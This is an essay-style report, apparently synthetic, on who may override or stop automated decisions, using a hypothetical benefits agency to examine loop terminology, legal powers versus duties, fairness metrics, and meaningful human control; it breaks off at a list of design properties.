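# From AI ethics norms to rules on who can stop or override a decision

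## What does it take to override an automated decision?

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or a process that a computer system produces or largely determines. Public agencies use such systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit, banks to approve credit, and employers to sort job applicants. Some systems use machine learning, and others apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

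Organisations that use automated decision systems commonly promise that people will monitor them and step in when an output is wrong. They seldom specify who may change an outcome, how late they may do so, or for what reasons, though whether anyone can step in depends on these details.

### A benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency checks 100,000 payments a month. On the first working day of each month, a model compares the claims with wage records and flags 2,000 payments as probable overpayments. The agency writes to those claimants the same day. Ten working days later, its software suspends each flagged payment unless a caseworker has cleared the flag. The agency has ten caseworkers, who can each review 15 files a day. The agency is the model's deployer, meaning the body that uses it, and the company that developed and supplied the model is the provider.

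The agency's ten caseworkers together review 150 files a day, so they finish 1,500 of the 2,000 flagged files within the limit of ten working days. The other 500 claimants lose their payment before anyone has opened their file. The shortfall comes from sending out all the flags at once. Over a month of 20 working days, the same staff could review 3,000 files, so they would keep up if the flags arrived evenly, at 100 a day.

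A caseworker who clears a flag overrides the model by replacing or cancelling its output in one case, and the other 1,999 flags stand. A stop halts the system itself, for all cases or for a class of them. Suppose a large employer's payroll software reported the same wages twice, and the model flagged hundreds of the employer's staff. Caseworkers could clear those flags one by one. Someone with the power to stop the system could halt suspensions for all of that employer's staff, or for the whole monthly run, at once. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override its output and, separately, to stop it.

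*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI systems, points out that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling someone. For example, the agency's software could pause all suspensions whenever flags for one employer jumped tenfold overnight.

An appeal is a review that the affected person requests after the decision. A claimant who writes on day twelve, when the payment has already been suspended, is appealing, and the rent may fall due before anyone replies. If the claimant had phoned on day four and a caseworker had cleared the flag, that would have been an override.

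The default is what happens to a case if nobody acts, and at this agency it is suspension. The agency could instead keep paying until a caseworker confirmed the overpayment. With the same model and staff, the 500 people whose files were unread would then still be receiving money on day eleven, some of them too much. Either default produces errors, and the choice between them determines whether claimants or the public lose money while the files wait.

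### In, on and over the loop

Policy papers usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common version, in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The agency's caseworkers are on the loop, because suspensions go ahead without their approval. They would be in the loop if one of them had to sign off on each suspension. The manager who sets the model's confidence threshold for flagging a payment and reads the error figures each quarter is over the loop.

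Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two positions by the human's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, modify or override them. They liken the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Engineers have long ranked automation on a numbered scale. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this as one more step in machine authority, although the human's role has changed in kind. The 500 unread files support their objection, since those claimants keep their payments under an approval rule and lose them under a veto rule.

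Under the scheme, the agency's ten-day window still counts as intervention during the decision, because the test is whether someone can act before the output takes effect. The label also depends on which process is being classified. The caseworkers are on the loop for the suspension but not for the letter, because it goes out on the first day and none of them can stop it.

Other authors use these terms differently. Singapore's data protection commission, the PDPC, uses "human-over-the-loop" in its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) for a supervisory role, which is closer to what most others call on the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "in the loop" for high- and medium-risk systems and "on the loop" for low-risk ones, and add "in command" for humans who keep the final say. Under their scheme, an agency that suspends people's income probably should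 not have its caseworkers on the loop. Human Rights Watch defined on-the-loop weapons as robots whose operator can override them, but counted some of these as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. By that standard, the agency has humans on the loop for 1,500 files and out of the loop for 500.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems. In the remote control of machines, sensor readings flow to a controller and instructions flow back, so a person can join a real loop. A benefits decision has no such return path. Their larger objection is that the metaphor reassures people without specifying who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. That objection seems right, because "on the loop" would accurately describe the ten caseworkers even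 if each had time for only one file a month.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight by time and by level. Control is operational and happens before or during the system's operation to prevent a failure. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance; it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. They borrow part of the distinction from research on company boards, which describes control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching what others do.

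On this reading, clearing a flag on day six is control, because it prevents the suspension. An appeal is remedial oversight, as is a later audit that leads the agency to repay people it wrongly cut off. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent harm only when combined with some control. If an auditor notices the duplicated wages on day three, that helps people only if someone can then halt the suspensions.

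The distinction between oversight and control is harder to apply than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a human quality inspector. The inspector's work counts as oversight if the inspector is treated as an outside check on the line, and as control if the inspector is treated as part of one larger system. They leave that choice to management, provided that it documents what the check is for and how it works. They also allow for "active" oversight, in which a person watches a running system and intervenes when needed. In one sitting, a caseworker exercises oversight by reading the file and control by clearing the flag.

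Most other recent work uses "oversight" for the whole activity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, including by halting a process or correcting a single output. The paper divides oversight into real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of a system's performance across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight, where an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect, so it uses "oversight" for much of what Manheim and Homewood call control.

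Baum and Laux are stricter in another way: they require an overseer to be outside the decision process, prepared and able to intervene. Having to approve every case therefore does not by itself make someone an overseer. If the agency required a caseworker to sign each suspension, Manheim and Homewood would class the signature as control, but Baum and Laux would not count it alone as oversight.

In a pledge or a statute, "the system is subject to human oversight" could mean that a caseworker can save a claimant's payment this week, or that a committee will read a report about it next year. It is safer to specify whether the power is an override, a stop or an appeal.

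### The parts of an authority rule

Naming the power to override a decision is not enough to make it usable, so an authority rule specifies how it can be used. Its core is the step at which a person can override or stop the decision, the actor who holds that power, and the basis for using it, meaning the grounds and evidence required. The rule also needs to state the effect of the act, including the default, and who reviews it later. The table shows what goes wrong at the benefits agency when each part is missing.

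| Part | What it settles | At the agency, if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Step | When someone can still act | A caseworker who opens a file on day eleven cannot tell whether she may lift the suspension or must send the claimant to appeal. |
| Actor | Who holds the power | A caseworker passes a doubtful file to her team leader, who passes it back, and the ten days run out. |
| Basis | Which grounds and what evidence suffice | One caseworker clears a flag after a phone call, while a colleague demands an employer's letter for the same mistake. |
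| Effect and default | What the act changes, and what happens if nobody acts | A cleared flag returns the next month because clearing it never corrected the record, and 500 unread files end in suspension because a programmer once set the software that way. |
| Review | Who checks the use of the power | A caseworker who clears all her 150 files unread looks as diligent in the statistics as one who reads every page. |

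Organisations most easily overlook the actor, because they have usually appointed someone to review the system's outputs. But a reviewer may not have the authority to change them. The EDPS's list of common false assumptions about oversight includes the belief that operators have the authority to decide. Its example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

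Existing proposals cover some of these parts. Manheim and Homewood offer a form for documenting each method of supervision, with fields for its timing, the risks it addresses, the human involvement, the conditions under which it works, how it can fail and how it will be reviewed. An agency that filled in the form honestly would probably notice the 500 unread files. But the form has no separate field for the grounds of an intervention, so it may not resolve the two caseworkers' disagreement about the employer's letter. *The Law of Stop* finds a wider gap in legal duties of oversight, which do not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or with what consequence if the halt comes too late or is a mistake. A caseworker who wrongly clears a flag costs the agency one overpayment, but an official who wrongly stops the whole run may let through every genuine overpayment that month.

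### What the pledge tells a caseworker

The agency has publicly pledged that its decisions are fair, transparent and accountable, and remain under meaningful human oversight. On day nine a caseworker opens the file of a man who appears to have earned two wages in one month. His bank statement suggests that his employer paid him early because of a public holiday. He has no letter from the employer, and getting one will take a week.

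She can find nothing in the pledge about whether a bank statement is enough. Clearing the flag seems fair to this claimant, but last week a colleague refused to clear another man's flag on the same evidence, and treating the two men alike would mean refusing again. Transparency requires the agency to explain the suspension to him, but it can do that after stopping his money. Accountability means that someone, possibly her, will answer for the result. She provides the human oversight, but the pledge does not specify whether she may clear the flag, extend the ten days while he gets the letter, or only write a note for her team leader. If she does nothing, the suspension takes effect by default tomorrow.

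The EDPS recommends that a welfare system alert a human operator, and hand over control where necessary, when records conflict with a claimant's declared income. That is a sensible improvement to the software and would bring this file to her desk sooner, but she would still need to know what she may do with it.

Pledges of this kind use a vocabulary that international bodies settled in 2019. On 8 April, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The last of the guidelines' seven requirements is accountability, and they also include an assessment list for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). In May, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are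 mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It calls for fairness, transparency and accountability, and for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight".

Since a 2024 revision, the OECD text has also mentioned overriding directly. It says mechanisms should ensure that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This gives loose grounds for an override but doesn't specify who can carry it out or how. The recommendation is not legally binding, and it addresses dozens of governments and every kind of AI system, so it could hardly specify what a caseworker may do on day nine. Her agency could, but its pledge only repeats the general words.

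## Why do fairness, transparency and accountability not say who may override?

Fairness, transparency and accountability impose duties on the agency or describe what a good decision looks like. To override the model, the caseworker on day nine needs a power, which is a legal or institutional ability to change someone's position. Here she would use it to cancel the suspension that awaits the man with two wages. A duty does not by itself give any particular person a power. If that is right, the agency could honour every word of its pledge and still have to decide separately who may clear his flag.

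People who write pledges would probably object to the last step, because a body that promises to be fair seems, in effect, to have told its staff to correct unfair results.

### Duties and powers

The American jurist Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, complained that lawyers tried to reduce every legal relation to a right or a duty. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to stay off. A power is a different relation. When a change in people's legal positions follows from acts that someone controls, rather than from events that nobody controls, the person whose control is paramount has the power to make the change. Anyone exposed to the change has what Hohfeld called a liability, and anyone unable to make it has a disability. An owner has the power to transfer property, and a sheriff with a court's writ has the power to sell a debtor's goods. Hohfeld compared the powers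 of public officers to those of agents who act for someone else, and a caseworker is in roughly that position.

Hohfeld also separated the legal power from the physical ability to use it and from the freedom to use it. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z can still transfer the land to Z, although the sale breaks the promise. A caseworker at the benefits agency can likewise have one of these without the others. A button marked "clear" on her screen gives her the physical ability. She has the power only if pressing it cancels the suspension rather than recording her opinion for a team leader. Even then, she may lack the freedom to use that power, because her manager may have forbidden her to treat a bank statement as grounds for pressing the button. Hohfeld found the word "authority" "very ambiguous and slippery", because lawyers used it both for the act of authorising someone and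 for the powers that resulted. An agency can make a similar mistake by assuming that staff with a login have authority.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a parallel distinction between kinds of rule. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* (Kramer, 2023) explains that a duty-imposing rule applies to people whatever they want, while a power-conferring rule sets out what someone has to do to produce a certain legal result. In Hart's example of a vote in a legislature, members who vote for a bill are not obeying the rule that requires a majority, and members who vote against it are not disobeying that rule. Someone who breaches a duty does wrong, whereas someone who tries to use a power without meeting its conditions achieves nothing. If only team leaders can clear flags, a caseworker who tries to clear one may have committed no offence, but the man's money will still stop.

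Officials often have a duty to use a power, and a single statute may create both. Kramer insists that the two remain separate even then, because the duty makes the act compulsory while the power makes it effective. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick disagreed, treating the rule that lets people make promises as one that imposes an obligation on anyone who says the right words. Kramer replies that before saying the words, a person has no obligation, only exposure to one. He adds that some powers create no obligations, since a person can also use a power to give someone a liberty or an immunity. Clearing a flag is closer to that kind of power, because it protects the claimant from this month's suspension.

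A defender of the pledge could give a better reply than MacCormick's by arguing that a duty to correct errors must include the power to correct them, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This seems right when the duty is precise enough. If the agency's handbook required each caseworker to correct any wrong flag in her own files, it would be perverse to argue that she lacked the power to do so. But such a rule specifies who must act and what they must do. The duties in the pledge fall on the agency as a whole, which can perform them through caseworkers, an appeals office or a committee, so they imply at most that someone at the agency has the power to correct an error.

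Legislators have followed the same pattern as the agency. According to *The Law of Stop*, state AI statutes in the United States impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. The article also examines some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, coded independently by two language models. In some of them, someone could have stopped the system but did not. When the harm in those cases was informational, economic or societal, as with biased risk scores, the missing element was mostly legal. Some practical means of intervening existed, but "no actor had clear authority to use it". Coding by language models is rough evidence, and the incidents concern stops more than overrides. Still, if regulators imposed duties without granting powers to intervene, many incidents of this kind would follow.

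### Three designs that fit the pledge

The agency could give its caseworkers the power to clear any flag before the suspension takes effect. If the caseworker accepts the man's bank statement on day nine and clears the flag, his payment arrives as usual, because someone opened his file in time. If his file had been among the 500 unread ones, he would have lost the payment even though ten people had the power to clear the flag.

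Alternatively, the agency could limit caseworkers to preparing files and give the power to override to an appeals officer, who may restore a payment only after it has been suspended and only based on new documents. The man's bank statement doesn't count because it is already in his file. His payment stops on day ten. The employer's letter arrives on day fourteen, the officer accepts it, and payments resume after a gap of at least four working days, or longer if other appeals are ahead of his.

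Under a third design, nobody may change an individual case. The model's owner, a manager, must have staff check a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 flags and must halt the whole batch if more than ten flags in the sample (5%) prove wrong. Suppose the checkers find that the man's flag is an error, along with seven others in the sample. That is only 4%, so the batch goes ahead and the agency suspends the man's payment even though its own staff have just found that he owes nothing. Three more errors in other people's files would have halted the batch and saved his payment, along with the payments of everyone who really had received too much. The result also depends heavily on chance. If exactly 4% of all the flags were wrong, a sample of 200 would still contain more than ten errors roughly one month in six.

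The agency could adopt any of these three designs without changing its pledge. Each applies one rule to every claimant and has people watching over the model. Under any of them, the agency could publish the design, send every claimant the reasons for a suspension, and name a director who answers for the results. Fairness, transparency and accountability do not define *meaningful* oversight, so they cannot settle whether a critic might be right that the third design hardly provides it.

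The second and third designs also have a rationale. Sometimes a person has good reason not to act on her own view of a case. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called this an exclusionary reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives his example of Ann, who is so tired after a stressful day that she should not act tonight on her own assessment of an important investment. An agency might think the same of caseworkers who get through 15 files a day. They would sometimes be right about a bank statement, but claimants and taxpayers would do better overall if caseworkers left the decision to an officer with more time. Supporters of the first design would answer that a missed rent payment does more harm than an overpayment that the agency can recover later. Both sides could sincerely claim to be arguing for fairness.

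### Fairness in numbers

Of the three norms, fairness might seem the likeliest to settle an individual case, because statisticians have given it exact definitions. One of them, predictive parity, requires that a flag be equally reliable in every group. Another, error rate balance, requires that the model make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two with an identity that holds within any group:

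FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

At the benefits agency, p is the base rate, the share of claimants in the group who are overpaid. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claimants who are overpaid. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of overpaid claimants the model misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correctly paid claimants the model flags.

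The identity follows from counting people. In this example, two groups of 2,000 claimants have overpayment rates of 50% and 20% (far higher than a real agency would see, but easy to follow), and the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In the first group, 1,000 people are overpaid and the model flags 700 of them. Since only 80% of its flags are right, it flags 875 people in total, 175 of them wrongly. The other 1,000 people in the group are correctly paid, so the false positive rate is 17.5%. In the second group, 400 people are overpaid and the model flags 280 of them. It flags 350 people in total, 70 of them wrongly, out of 1,600 who are correctly paid, so the false positive rate is 4.4%. Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but a correctly paid person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged.

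Chouldechova derived this to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The tool's developer, Northpointe, answered that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. These findings could both be correct, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white defendants did. When base rates differ, a score with equal PPVs cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes an exception for perfect prediction, where the false positive rate is zero in every group.

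A caseworker can't work out from a target false positive rate which file to change. To lower the first group's rate to 4.4%, the agency would have to withdraw about 131 of that group's 175 wrong flags. If caseworkers can tell which flags are wrong, they should clear all 245 wrong flags across both groups, because each one is a mistake. If they can't tell, they could equalise the rates by clearing three-quarters of the first group's flags at random, but this would also release 525 people who had received too much and raise the share of overpayments that the agency misses in that group from 30% to 82.5%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a similar effect in pretrial detention, where making predictions worse for black defendants can bring their false positive rate level with that of white defendants. Courts then detain people who are "simply unlucky" instead of those who pose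 the greatest risk.

A more orderly way to equalise the rates is to move the threshold at which the model flags someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through a case with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Using the same threshold for both gives false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and also brings the two groups' false negative rates close together. But nobody in the first group benefits, and nearly three times as many innocent people in the second are flagged. By Chouldechova's identity, only about 54% of the second group's flags would then be correct, down from 68.5%. Whether or not this is an improvement, a caseworker cannot make the change, because the manager sets the threshold.

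A caseworker may reasonably think of fairness as treating like cases alike, not as a matter of rates. That reading can be applied to a single file. Her colleague refused a similar case last week, so she could restore consistency either by refusing this one too or by clearing its flag and having the earlier case reopened. The second option requires power over her colleague's decision as well as her own files. Chouldechova herself cautions that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and neither reading identifies who should act.

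### Information and answerability

Transparency gives people information. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) note in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, their training framework for engineers and ethics reviewers, that valuing transparency does not settle what an organisation should disclose, to whom, or under what conditions. Suppose the agency settles these questions generously. Its letter to the man on the first day shows the two wage entries, their dates, the score the model gave him and the threshold he crossed. He sees the mistake at once and phones. The letter is equally informative under all three designs, but the call has different results. Under the first, it leads to an override. Under the second, a clerk tells him to wait for the suspension and then appeal. Under the third, the clerk agrees that he is right but explains that nobody may change an individual result.

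Information does help people use a power that already exists. A caseworker who cannot see the dates of the wage entries can hardly judge whether one was early, and an appeals officer needs to know what the model relied on. Transparency can also lead to new powers if enough suspended claimants complain to a newspaper and the agency rewrites its procedure, though the change comes too late for those claimants.

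Accountability determines who must explain a result and bear the consequences, usually after the event. A director may have to answer to parliament for every suspension the agency makes without being able to open a single file, while the caseworker who can clear flags never has to defend the figures. Gaube and colleagues' template for describing human oversight has separate entries for authority and responsibility. In their air traffic control example, controllers have the authority to override or ignore an AI system's recommendations in their own sector, and they are responsible for situations that could cause an incident in that sector or at its boundary with the next one. Taken literally, this makes a controller responsible for a conflict at the boundary but able to override recommendations on only one side of it. Controllers can presumably close this gap by calling the neighbouring sector.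 The gap may be much wider in an agency that blames people for wrong suspensions they had no power to prevent.

If accountability requires control, nobody should answer for what they could not change. This is an attractive principle for assigning blame, but it does not determine who may override a decision. An agency can comply by giving the caseworker the power to override or by moving the blame to someone who already has it, which leaves the man's file unchanged.

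### Making the norms more specific

Philosophers' standard remedy for norms that are too general to apply is to make them more specific. Henry Richardson proposed this in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), in preference to deducing an answer from the norm or weighing it against other norms by intuition. According to Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), anything that satisfies the specified norm must also satisfy the original, and the specified norm must add a substantive clause that is relevant to the original. Such clauses can settle what someone is to do, when, why, how and to whom, and also who is to do it. In medical ethics, for instance, respect for autonomy can be specified as following the advance directives that patients wrote while they were competent.

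This objection is serious because "when", "why" and "by whom" correspond closely to the step, basis and actor of an authority rule. The agency could specify fairness as a norm that caseworkers clear a flag before day ten if bank records show that an employer paid a wage early, and the man would then keep his money.

However, the agency could just as easily specify fairness to mean that an appeals officer restores a suspended payment when the claimant produces a new document. That version also meets Richardson's conditions, but it leaves the man without his money for at least four days. Furlan observes that specification needs a method for comparing rival specifications of the same norm, and doubts that its supporters have fully worked one out. He also cites the bioethicist Robert Veatch, who suspects that people who specify principles have already ranked them. Richardson's method can therefore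 turn a pledge of fairness into a rule on who may override a decision, but someone has to choose that rule for reasons the pledge does not contain.

Another difficulty goes back to Hohfeld's landowner. Specified norms tell people what they must, must not or may do. A norm that a caseworker "may clear" a flag permits her to clear it, but does not make a cleared flag cancel the suspension. The agency also has to provide for that, which means changing its procedures and probably its software.

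Furlan's deeper objection to specification is that morally relevant facts can combine in a potentially infinite number of ways, so no finite list of clauses will cover them. He also recalls Hart's warning that the language of rules always leaves room for interpretation. Some claimant will receive two wages in a month for a reason nobody foresaw, such as back pay after a tribunal case. If Furlan is right, an agency cannot list every valid ground for clearing a flag, but it can name the person who decides the cases its list does not cover. That is a fairly good reason to settle who decides first.

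### The uses of vagueness

Another defence is that pledges are vague for good reason. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave an economic version of this argument. A rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver took reasonable care. Rules take more work to write because someone has to settle the content in advance, but standards take more work to use because everyone who faces one has to work out the content again. Rules are therefore worth writing for situations that come up often, and writing one for a situation that may never arise would be wasteful.

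The early wage comes up often at the agency, where caseworkers review 18,000 files a year. If one file in twenty raises the question of whether a bank statement is enough, and a caseworker spends ten minutes asking colleagues each time, the agency loses 150 hours a year. A manager could settle the question in an afternoon. For the tribunal back pay, however, a standard such as "clear the flag if the overpayment is probably not real" would take less work.

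But a standard works only if somebody has the power to decide what it requires. In the careless driving case, a judge has that power, and nobody disputes it. Kaplow's reasoning supports leaving the grounds of an override vague in unusual cases, but not leaving it unclear who may override. He also treats how detailed a law is as separate from when its content is decided, so a rule can be very simple. "Any caseworker may clear any flag before day ten" is short. It settles in advance who may act and what step they may take, and leaves the grounds almost entirely to the caseworker's judgement. A standard's timing is also a problem here, because if the agency decides only afterwards what its pledge required on day nine, the man has already missed his rent.

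The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the political version of the defence. People who disagree deeply can still agree on abstractions such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, and in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) regards such agreements as crucial to making constitutions. Similarly, governments could endorse the wording on fairness in the OECD's AI principles because it did not commit them to any one theory of fairness.

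That explains why the general words exist, and it is a fair defence of the people who negotiated them, but a weaker one of an agency that copies them. Sunstein describes a second kind of agreement, on particular doctrines and practices, as crucial to life under a constitution once it exists. Sunstein (1995) had already emphasised this kind in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*: when people in a legal dispute disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular and try to agree on that. The agency's staff could do the same. One caseworker may think that fairness means equal error rates, and another that it means giving each claimant a hearing. They could still agree that a bank statement showing an early wage is enough to clear a flag, and that any caseworker may clear it.

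### Mittelstadt and a later reply

In the best-known criticism of AI principles, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that the problem lies more with the profession than with the principles. Medicine also relies on a few broad principles, but he argued that AI developers lack what makes them work for doctors: common aims and duties to the people they serve, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

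On that view, a mature AI profession could in time make its principles effective. The argument from duties and powers is narrower and would still hold if that happened. A hospital has all the advantages Mittelstadt lists, yet it still has to decide whether a nurse may refuse a dose that an algorithm recommends or must call a doctor first. His third point, the lack of methods, comes closest to the caseworker's difficulty, and it is the one later authors have tried hardest to answer.

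Prégent and Grinbaum are among them. They accept that people can know human oversight matters without knowing what form it should take, who should carry it out, or at which stages. Their remedy is a three-hour training session in which small groups take a realistic case, identify the ethical issues, match each issue to one of seven standard requirements, and choose measures from a prepared portfolio. Critics including Mittelstadt had objected that a fixed set of questions cannot replace ethical judgement, because what a requirement means depends on the context. Prégent and Grinbaum respond by having the groups argue about their choices, and they present neither the checklist nor the portfolio as complete.

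A group that worked on the benefits agency would very likely notice that nobody had decided who may clear a flag, which the people who wrote the agency's pledge did not notice. The group might file the problem under oversight, fairness or accountability, since Prégent and Grinbaum allow one issue to fall under several requirements, and it could then recommend any of the three designs with a respectable justification. But it could not put the design into force, because its engineers, ethics reviewers and students have no power to decide what a cleared flag does to a payment. The head of the agency may have that power, or it may take an act of the legislature.

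## What does "meaningful" add to human oversight?

The benefits agency has pledged *meaningful* human oversight, which seems to require more than the presence of ten caseworkers. This requirement might rule out some of the three designs that fairness, transparency and accountability all allow: overrides by caseworkers, later appeals to an officer, or a halt to the whole batch based on a sample. The main theories of meaningful control and oversight do exclude some arrangements, but most do so only after the agency has decided what purpose the human should serve.

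### A phrase from the weapons debate

The word "meaningful" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. Many people wanted to keep a human in or on the loop, but *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that this seemed insufficient because a person may be unable to supervise a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, which in 2013 called on the UK government to regulate such weapons. Moyes wanted people to have this control "over individual attacks". This standard is demanding because a commander who launches a weapon that then picks several targets controls the operation but not each attack.

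The US Department of Defense uses a looser phrase in its Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before the launch, so this wording could allow a weapon that nobody supervises in flight. The directive also calls for trained operators to be able to readily understand the weapon, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Wood regards the stricter standard as a disguised ban that would also forbid existing anti-missile systems that often work without a human in or on the loop.

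The UN's expert group on these weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the rival terms "judgment" and "control". Wood suggests that some states had found the older term too politicised. The new wording has not led to a treaty. In November 2026 the 128 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument",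 without settling its legal status.

Armed forces are setting the standard for human control through what they build and use. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that many international initiatives accept the principle of human control, but that the quality of control required is unclear. Air defence systems usually have a human in or on the loop. The operator often has little to do for long periods, then gets a couple of seconds to make a decision using a system that is hard to understand. Bode links these conditions to the shooting down of civilian airliners and to attacks on friendly forces. The agency's caseworkers have days instead of seconds, but the agency could lower its standard in a similar way if it came to treat 500 unread files a month as normal.

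### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered the detailed theory that policymakers lacked. The theory comes from work on free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see a strong reason to go outside and still be unable to go, so the process does not respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both requirements to whole systems of people and machines.

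They call the requirement to respond to reasons tracking. The system has to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. To make this precise, they use a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method for finding out whether some proposition P is true tracks P if:

- the method would not report P if P were false, and
- the method would report P if P were true.

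The test covers situations that have not happened yet, so a good record is not enough to pass it. For example, one image classifier successfully separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

At the agency, P is "this claimant has received too much". The man with two wages in one month has received the right amount, but the model flags him because it responds to the number of wages in a calendar month, much as the classifier responded to snow. A caseworker who clears his flag restores tracking, because the theory assesses people and machines together. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this approach with classic engineering control theory, which focuses on the controller's causal influence over the machine. Tracking can therefore improve without anyone intervening in a case.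 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The agency could similarly make employers report the period each wage covers, so that the model no longer counts an early payment as a second month's wage.

Whether the sampling design passes depends on whose reasons count. Under that design, the agency suspends the man's payment after its own staff have found that he owes nothing. The system doesn't respond to the reason that people should receive what the law grants them, but it responds exactly as it should if the relevant reason is the director's wish to keep wrong flags below 5%. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition doesn't settle whose reasons count. They also accept that someone can have meaningful control and use it for bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon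 for an unlawful attack.

Tracing adapts the requirement that the process be one's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects. This understanding can come well before the outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

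A system fails the tracing condition if no single person understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the provider's engineers might know that the model ignores pay periods and rely on caseworkers to notice, while the manager who answers for wrongful suspensions believes the model checks them. Telling the manager how the model works might fix this, but hiring more caseworkers would not.

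Tracking helps with the basis of an authority rule. The bank statement is relevant because it bears on whether the man received too much, but tracking does not settle whether a statement is sufficient proof. Tracing requires a suitable person, who could be the manager, an engineer or a caseworker. The theory does not specify a step, since under it a controller need not be close to the outcome in space or time.

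### Four properties for designers

Engineers cannot build directly to conditions this abstract. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four more practical properties from them:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it can work and where it ought to, and it stays within those boundaries.
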